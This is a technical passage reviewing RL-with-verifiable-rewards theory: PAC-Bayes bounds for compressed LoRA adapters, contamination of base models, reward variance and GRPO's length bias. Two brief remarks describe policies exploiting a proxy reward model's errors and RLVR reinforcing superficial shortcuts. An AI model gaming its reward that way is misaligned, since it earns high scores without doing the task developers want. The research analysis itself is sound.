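The error then splits into two parts. The first is the difference between the model's average pass rate on the population and on the $m$ training prompts. The second is the difference between that training average and the score from $n$ rollouts per prompt. Zhu and colleagues bound each part with Hoeffding's inequality and the description-length weights. Adding the two bounds gives their theorem, including the factor of $1+1/\sqrt n$.

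Scoring 64 rollouts on each of 456,285 maths prompts would take 29 million responses. Zhu and colleagues instead scored a random sample of $m_0=4{,}096$ training prompts, which adds a third term:

$$R(h)\ge\hat R_{m_0}(h)-\Big(1+\tfrac1{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}$$

Here $C$ is the size of the adapter in bits, and $\hat R_{m_0}$ is the average score on the sampled prompts.

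### Train large, then compress

The theorem holds no matter how the developer found the final weights, so only the finished adapter has to be small. Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, Progressive RLVR, uses this freedom in three stages.

1. It trains a teacher, a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty.
2. It distils the teacher into a student that uses TinyLoRA, with 16 trained numbers at each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all. The student writes the responses, and the training signal at each token is how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.
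3. It rounds each of the student's numbers to one of five values and compresses the result.

The random matrices inside TinyLoRA come from a seed fixed in advance, so they add nothing to the description. The five values take 80 bits, and recording which of ten rounding schemes was best takes another 4. The maths student comes to 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), a summary of the work, estimates that even a rank-1 LoRA is more than 500 times too large to give a penalty of about 0.1 with 500,000 prompts.

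The four domains were maths, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL, in which the model turns a question into a database query. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of standard LoRA fine-tuning. At 95% confidence, the bounds were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

Training the tiny adapter directly with RL, without a teacher, lowered the bound by about 15 points on average. This fits the idea that a model learns more from a signal at every token than from one reward per response. However, the full pipeline has two 200-step training runs and the direct version may have had only one, so extra training could account for part of the difference. The training configuration also lists a single random seed. The rank-1 LoRA's bound was still poor on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, where it was only slightly above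 random guessing and below the model's accuracy before training.

Every version lost too much accuracy when rounded to one bit per number, and with many bits the penalty grew faster than the accuracy.

### Recomputing the penalty

For maths, $C\ln2$ is 5,355, and the two logarithmic terms bring the numerator to 5,377. Dividing by twice the number of prompts and taking the square root gives 0.077. The factor for 64 rollouts raises this to 0.086, and the subsampling term adds 0.022. The total is 10.9 percentage points. The same calculation for every domain gives:

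| Domain | Prompts | Adapter (bits) | Prompt term | Rollout term | Subsampling term | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The totals match the reported range of 6 to 11 points. (The blog summary gives the subsample as 14,096 prompts, which would make the range 5 to 10, so 4,096 is probably correct.) Two smaller figures don't match. Zhu and colleagues report a prompt term of 7 to 8 points for all three smaller domains, which is right only for maths. Their separate bound for Text-to-SQL's training reward is 0.08 below the measured value, but the formula gives a gap of about 0.12, because that reward runs from −1 to 1 and doubling the range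 doubles the penalty.

The bound could also be a little tighter. The evaluation rollouts came from a student that had finished training, so the rollout term doesn't need to cover every possible adapter. A single application of Hoeffding's inequality can cover both the choice of 4,096 prompts and the sampling of responses. This reduces the maths penalty from 10.9 to 9.8 points and makes the Gumbel trick unnecessary here.

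### What the guarantee covers

The bound applies to the rounded student. The teacher belongs to the same family of describable models, so it has a bound too, but its description is so long that this bound would be vacuous. The student's bound holds only for the sampling settings used in the evaluation, a temperature of 1 and at most 4,096 tokens per response. Each of the four domains has its own bound with a 5% chance of failure, so all four hold together with at least 80% confidence.

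The bound applies to average accuracy, which can hide a complete failure on one kind of problem and doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a shortcut that reaches the right answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* found such shortcuts on two combinatorial problems, where RLVR improved scores but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics. Zhu and colleagues interpret their margins over the base model as new capabilities. The largest margin seems to be on Text-to-SQL, where the base model started at about 4% and answers had to follow a strict format. The bound doesn't separate learning the format from learning to write better queries.

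The assumption that prompts are independent draws from one distribution also narrows the guarantee. The SQL data has about 2.5 million questions but only 16,583 databases, or roughly 153 questions per database. The bound is reasonable for new questions about the same databases. But questions that share a database aren't independent samples of performance on new databases, and counting each database once would raise the penalty to nearly 50 points.

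The sample size matters just as much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that companies could use such bounds to verify models tuned on their own data, but most companies would need a far smaller adapter or far more data. With 10,000 prompts, the maths adapter's penalty would be 58 points even if the developer scored every prompt.

### A test set of 4,096 prompts

A developer could instead set aside 4,096 prompts, 0.9% of the maths data, and score the finished model on them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% lower bound only 1.9 points below the measured accuracy. That gap is less than a fifth of the penalty for maths, and the method works equally well for the teacher. Distillation and rounding lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points in the three domains other than Text-to-SQL, so the teacher's lower bound from a test set would be at least 11 points above the student's PAC-Bayes bound in those domains.

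The teacher and student each took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they trained on at most 25,600 of the 456,285 maths prompts, or 5.6%. The runs therefore didn't use the advantage usually claimed for PAC-Bayes, which is that it lets a developer train on all the data. Most of the 4,096 prompts used to measure "training" accuracy were also new to the adapter. If the training batches were random, the unused prompts were already a test set, and computing a bound on them would have taken no data away from training. The margin of that bound would have been 2.5 points, even after allowing for the choice among ten rounding schemes.

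The unused prompts can count toward $m$ because the theorem doesn't require training to use every prompt, but the result depends on them. If the sample had contained only the 25,600 prompts that training could have used, the penalty would have been at least 36 points.

Zhu and colleagues use a test set to bound how accurate a student trained in one domain is in another. The adapter's size does not appear in that theorem because the student is fixed before the new prompts are drawn. In nine of the twelve pairings of training and test domains, the bound was above the base model's accuracy. The maths student's bound on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model, while the SQL student's bound on maths was 4.0 points below it.

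One advantage of PAC-Bayes is that its guarantee covers every adapter in the family at once, so a developer can compare any number of them on the same prompts and report the best. A test set becomes slightly less reliable with each comparison. With 4,096 prompts, the developer could choose among about $10^{40}$ models fixed in advance before the margin reached 10.9 points. The problem is more serious when test results influence later training.

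The bound also explains why the model does well on new problems. A 7,726-bit change can't contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of unrelated problems, so if it raises accuracy on most of them, it must have captured something they share. This explanation covers only the change from the base model, not what the base model already contained. The more interesting result may be the empirical finding that most of what the teacher learned fits in less than a kilobyte.

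### Had the base model seen the prompts?

The rule that a prior can't use the training prompts applies here to the base model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) state that the base model must be independent of the sample, but may depend on the distribution the sample was drawn from.

Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, and its pretraining data could have included any of the prompts. The maths prompts come from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of problems and solutions public since 2024. The general-knowledge prompts include MMLU and other well-known benchmarks, and the programming and SQL collections were public by 2025. It is also not entirely clear which model served as the base. Zhu and colleagues call Qwen3.5-4B pre-trained, but Qwen's model card under that name describes the weights as post-trained. Post-training often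 uses maths problems with known answers, so if the base was post-trained, it could have seen some of the maths prompts at that stage too.

Even partial memorisation could make the bound fail. If the base model had memorised the answers to 20% of the prompts and would otherwise have solved half of those, the measured accuracy would be 10 points too high, about as much as the whole penalty for maths. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found an extreme version of this effect in a controlled experiment that pretrained small models on data containing problems from the MATH test set. The models' scores fell back to the uncontaminated level when the problems had different wording or numbers.

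The evidence for earlier Qwen models is mixed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that a Qwen2.5 model could recover 39.2% of MATH-500 problems from the first 40% of each question. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives Qwen3-4B a contamination score of 45.9% on MATH, compared with 14.8% for the older and smaller Pythia-1.4B, and concludes that Qwen3-4B's pretraining data included part of the benchmark. Some of that gap may reflect ability, since a stronger model can complete predictable text that wasn't in its training data.

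*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested models for memorisation by giving them the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B reproduced the rest exactly in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a looser matching rule, half to three quarters of the apparent memorisation came from problems with eight words or fewer left to complete. After a comparison with other model families, only the Qwen2.5 models still showed clear signs of memorisation.

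However, a low score doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. A distilled model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 2.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Anand therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence. None of these tests covers Qwen3.5-4B or the prompts that Zhu and colleagues used, so the independence assumption is unverified but not refuted.

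The bound could still support a narrower claim despite some contamination. If pretraining had covered an entire collection of problems and the training prompts were drawn at random from it, the base model would not depend on which problems were drawn. The bound would then be valid for other problems in that collection, though not for newly written ones.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by excluding pretrained models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses compression to certify models built by AI research agents, and bars the agents from loading pretrained weights on tasks such as ImageNet, where the weights might already reflect the validation data. A method for fine-tuning pretrained models can't exclude them.

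Contamination would affect an ordinary test set from the same collection just as badly, but a test set is much easier to replace. A new test set needs about 4,000 problems written after the base model was finished, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound with the same penalty as before would need more than 450,000. An easier check is to change the numbers in a few thousand training problems, recompute the answers and measure how far the student's accuracy falls. If the new versions aren't harder, a drop of several points would suggest that the bound relies on memorised answers.

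### Results since July 2026

No direct replication or larger RLVR version seems to have appeared by early December. In the closest later work, Lamb and colleagues used TinyLoRA and supervised learning to fine-tune judges, models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. They tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main change to the adapter was sharing one rounding scale across all layers, which reduced the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 576 bits to 80.

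With adapters this small, the bounds were non-vacuous even with 792 training examples. For a 1-billion-parameter judge on that dataset, the bound on the error rate was 39.4%, and the measured error was 20.4%. With about 300,000 examples from another dataset, the bound was 22.6% and the measured error 21.3%. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds in every case.

Lamb and colleagues also compared their bounds with held-out data. PAC-Bayes was better until they held out around 10% of the examples on the two smallest datasets, and around 1% on a dataset of about 29,000 examples. The method has a realistic use when labels are scarce, the base model is already good at the task, and a few dozen bits are enough to adapt it.

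They also used a tighter inequality than Hoeffding's, which helps most when accuracy is far from 50%. If a maths student scored 90%, this inequality would reduce the prompt term in the RLVR bound from 7.7 points to about 5.2.

The size of the base model doesn't appear in either bound. A model with 400 billion parameters and a 7,726-bit adapter would have the same penalty as Qwen3.5-4B. But nobody has shown that RLVR on a model that large can keep most of its gains in an adapter that small.

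## Reward variance and gradient bias as tested predictions

A theory with unusable constants can still predict which of two training runs will learn faster. For language models, one line of work predicts that training stalls on prompts whose responses all earn about the same reward, so a less accurate reward model can sometimes train a better policy if its rewards vary more. Another predicts that GRPO makes wrong answers longer. Experiments mostly agree with both predictions, but they are better evidence for simple facts about the policy gradient than for the published bounds.

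### Equal rewards and vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's gradient vanishes when the policy's responses earn nearly equal rewards, even if a much better response exists. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert\le 6\,T\,\Lambda\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses, and $T$ is the response length. $\Lambda$ limits how far the next-token logits move per unit of change in the weights. The bound doesn't depend on the mean reward, and it also holds for PPO at the start of each batch.

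The proof splits responses by how far their reward is from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, those more than $c$ away have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4T\Lambda\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient norm. The other responses contribute at most $2T\Lambda c$. Setting $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ gives a total bound of $6T\Lambda\sigma^{2/3}$.

A shorter argument gives a much better bound. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the gradient unchanged, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its length to $\sigma$ times the typical length of the gradient of a response's log-probability. The contributions of different tokens are uncorrelated, so that typical length is at most $\sqrt T\Lambda$, and

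$$\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert\le\sqrt T\,\Lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

For 1,000-token responses, 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of 1%, this limit is $3.1\Lambda$, compared with about $1{,}290\Lambda$ from the published theorem. The gradient can't exceed $15.8\Lambda$ at any pass rate, so the published bound is vacuous here and becomes informative only at pass rates below about one in 55 million.

With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, the same factor that multiplies the Gradient Gap in the policy gradient. If the gap stays the same size, lowering the pass rate from 50% to 1% makes the gradient about 25 times smaller.

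Sampling adds a separate problem. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so only about 8% of groups give any signal. Larger groups would include a success more often, but without normalisation the average gradient would still be about 25 times smaller than at a 50% pass rate.

### Tests with and without sampling noise

Razin and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. Three datasets had many prompts with low rewards and almost no reward variance. If low variance hinders RL, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward should predict how much RL changes that reward. It should be a poorer predictor for supervised fine-tuning, whose gradient needn't vanish when reward variance is low. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation was 0.48 for RL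 and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, which asks for descriptions of tables, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On the film-review dataset IMDB, where most low-variance prompts already had high rewards, both correlations were 0.72.

They then ruled out poor sampling as the cause by using classification tasks small enough to compute exact gradients. They trained networks to spread probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. RL made little progress on those examples, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. RL also failed in a version where the initial reward was fairly high, so a low starting reward wasn't the cause.

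These tests don't separate low variance from poor coverage, because a suboptimal policy with low variance must have poor coverage. If the best reward exceeds the mean by $\Delta$, the policy's chance of earning it is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\Delta^2)$ by Cantelli's inequality. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.5$, that bound is 0.04%. Poor coverage doesn't imply low variance, since a policy can produce a wide mix of bad and mediocre responses and almost never the best one, as can happen during coverage collapse. Variance is easier to measure than coverage because measuring it doesn't require knowing the best response.

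On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates reduced it. A supervised phase before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the steps, still led to 96% of the reward reached after the full phase. This fits the theory, but supervised training also taught the models what the task was. Before that training, they often continued the input text instead of answering.

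### When a less accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank every pair correctly and still give all likely responses almost the same score, which makes the reward variance low.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that such a model makes training slow. They assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. Without a KL penalty, the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by $\Delta$ is at least

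$$t\ge\frac{1-e^{-\Delta/9}}{8\,T^2\Lambda^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\overline{\mathrm{Var}}^{\,1/3}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts under the initial policy. This holds for any reward function used to measure progress, including the true reward.

The constants again make the bound uninformative. The shorter argument above implies that reward can't rise faster than $T\Lambda^2$, regardless of the variance. For a gain of 0.1 and 512-token responses, the theorem improves on that limit only if the average variance is below about $2\times10^{-14}$.

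A further theorem shows that, when each response has its own logit, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. In the proof, the accurate model's scores all lie within a tiny interval, while the inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to the rest. The best reward model can also depend on the policy, because a policy that almost never produces the highly scored response has almost no reward variance under the inaccurate model.

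Rescaling would restore any variance lost by shrinking all rewards equally, so Razin and colleagues normalised every reward model. They took a Pythia-2.8B model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm and trained it with the REINFORCE method of Ahmadian and colleagues on 8,284 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward, and trained five other reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy and from UltraFeedback. Because they scaled the total variance across prompts and responses to 1, the variance in the table is roughly the share due to differences between responses to the same prompt.

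| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

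After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from a proxy level off sooner and can reverse as the policy exploits the proxy's errors.

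The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They cover the five trained reward models and the shrunken one. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so they can't show which property matters. Only the shrunken reward separates the two, and Razin and colleagues made it by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts. This removed nearly all the signal on those prompts, so slow progress was almost guaranteed. The finding that a proxy outperformed the unmodified true reward early in training is much better evidence, because few people would have expected it.

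In another check, every reward model was rescaled to have the same average variance within prompts. This makes the theorem's bound the same for every model, yet the original variances still predicted which reward models led to faster training. The original variance was therefore probably a proxy for something else, such as how the signal was distributed over prompts.

They also trained Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. As predicted, the best reward model differed between policies. But the reward model with the highest variance for every policy was also inaccurate. Training with it raised its own score the most but did not produce the highest true reward.

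### Tests from 2026

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports training four language models with 13 reward models each. It introduces a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors that are harmless under the theory, such as overrating a response that still scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory still explains only a small part of what makes a reward model useful.

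One of their experiments shows why higher variance isn't always better. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints on each response. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both.

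Suppose the policy initially meets the easy constraint 50% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. The half-point reward then has a variance of 0.067, about seven times the all-or-nothing reward's 0.0099. The half-point reward could still train a worse policy. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

*p1* (2026) found support for the variance theory in a related setting, where RL trains a model to write system prompts. Across ten AIME problems, the gain in training reward rose linearly with the variance between system prompts. Training on the whole AIME 2024 set brought no improvement, while training on a single problem with enough variance did. Ten problems are too few to establish a general rule, but the experiment did test the theory, since low-variance problems could easily have improved just as much.

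*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses variance to argue for training on separate grading criteria instead of one combined score. Within groups, the variance was 0.10 for the combined score and 0.17 for the accuracy criterion. But averaging criteria tends to lower variance anyway, and the measurement used a frozen model, so the comparison doesn't show that lower variance slowed learning.

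### Dropping prompts whose rollouts all tie

Some recipes, including DAPO, discard groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, then sample more prompts until the batch is full. With 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty, those groups have no gradient. Discarding them saves computation and keeps the number of useful groups steady, which justifies the practice without a theorem about variance.

Hard prompts still need many rollouts even if training filters out groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail. At a pass rate of 1%, filling a batch with 512 mixed groups of eight takes about 6,600 groups, or 53,000 rollouts. Permanently removing a prompt after one uniform group is riskier than filtering out the group, because eight failures barely distinguish a pass rate of 1% from zero.

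Uniform groups can also do harm if the reward includes anything besides correctness. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all answers are right or all are wrong, secondary rewards for length or format determine the advantages. Suppose eight answers are wrong and four of them get a bonus of 0.01 for being short. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as in a group with four right answers and four wrong ones. Without the division, they would be only ±0.005. A filter that removes only groups whose total rewards are all equal would keep this group.

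### Why GRPO lengthens wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two biases in GRPO that the ordinary policy gradient does not have. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the other from dividing by the length of each response.

The length bias follows from a short calculation. Leaving aside the standard deviation, GRPO's average on-policy step is a rescaled policy gradient for a different reward,

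$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-p(x)}{|y|}$$

with the pass rate $p(x)$ held fixed during the step. At a pass rate of 50%, a wrong answer earns −0.005 if it has 100 tokens but only −0.0005 if it has 1,000. A correct answer earns +0.005 or +0.0005. GRPO therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Liu and colleagues argued that this bias contributed to the growth in response length that developers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

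They tested the prediction with Dr. GRPO, their variant that removes both divisions. Their code instead divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, which rescales every response equally. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, responses initially grew longer with both methods as rewards rose. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on five benchmarks were also substantially shorter than GRPO's. The difference in length was similar for a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra maths pretraining.

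Both methods had about the same accuracy, so the benefit was fewer tokens. The paper's headline score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 is weak evidence about the correction, because it amounts to 13 of 30 problems and the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored from 0% to 16.7% depending on the prompt template.

The bias in GRPO also appeared in PPO code. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

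Samineni and colleagues separately derived the same length bias. In their experiments, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. This is consistent with the prediction but is a less direct test than removing the division. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of correct and incorrect training samples with the corrected method and found the same performance trends as with GRPO, so the length bias evidently didn't drive those results. Verma's practice guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate, but this recommendation doesn't count as a replication.

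### The weaker case against dividing by the standard deviation

The argument that dividing by the standard deviation does harm is much less convincing. With 0/1 rewards and very large groups, this division changes the objective for each prompt from $p$, the probability that the policy solves it, to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Both objectives are highest when the policy always solves the prompt, but they weight progress on easy, medium and hard prompts differently.

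*What Broke & Why* says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, but this is true only of the rarer kind of response. With one success in eight responses, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the absolute values add up to 5.3. With four successes and four failures, they add up to 8, so balanced groups still have more total weight.

The table gives the average weight on the Gradient Gap, relative to a prompt with a pass rate of 50%.

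| Pass rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Weight without division | Weight with division, groups of 8 | Weight with division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0040 | 0.0057 | 0.063 |

At a pass rate of 1%, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the relative weight by five in very large groups but only by 1.4 in groups of eight. Most small groups contain no success, so normalisation can't recover a signal from them.

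Giving hard prompts more weight may even help. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable number that set its pass rate. GRPO put 17.0% of its gradient on prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90%, and raised the average pass rate of the initially hardest quarter to 99% within 150 steps. Larger steps may explain part of this progress. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which can't exceed 0.5, so every step is at least twice as large as it would be without the division at the same learning rate. The simulated prompts also share no weights, so the result may not carry over to language models.

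Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, so their experiment doesn't show what each one did. Removing them one at a time, with the learning rate tuned for each version, would settle whether dividing by the standard deviation matters.

### Did the theorems do the work?

Both theories make predictions about something a developer can measure, the variance of rewards in one case and the length of wrong answers in the other. Both also predict a difference between runs, so the unknown constants matter less, as they did in the information count that anticipated the success of very small adapters. The first theory's prediction would have failed if the true reward had beaten every proxy from the first epoch, and the second's if wrong answers had kept growing after the division by length was removed.

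The experiments on reward variance relied only on the claim that lower variance means slower progress and didn't test the exponents of 2/3 and −1/3, so the idea behind the theorem was more useful than the theorem itself. The 2025 proof adds the non-obvious result that low variance also limits the higher derivatives, which prevents the gradient from recovering quickly. Its constants are far too loose to predict how long a stall will last.

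Liu and colleagues calculated the average update exactly, without a convergence theorem. The calculation identified a particular division in the code, and they tested its effect by removing it. The calculation doesn't predict whether responses will get longer overall, because the division favours shorter correct answers as well as longer wrong ones.

The variance theory still needs an equally direct test. A researcher could change the spacing of the true reward's scores without changing their order, then rescale each version to the same total variance. Every version would have perfect accuracy and differ only in how it spaces the scores. If the versions with more variance within prompts didn't speed up training, the theory would be wrong about what makes a reward model useful.
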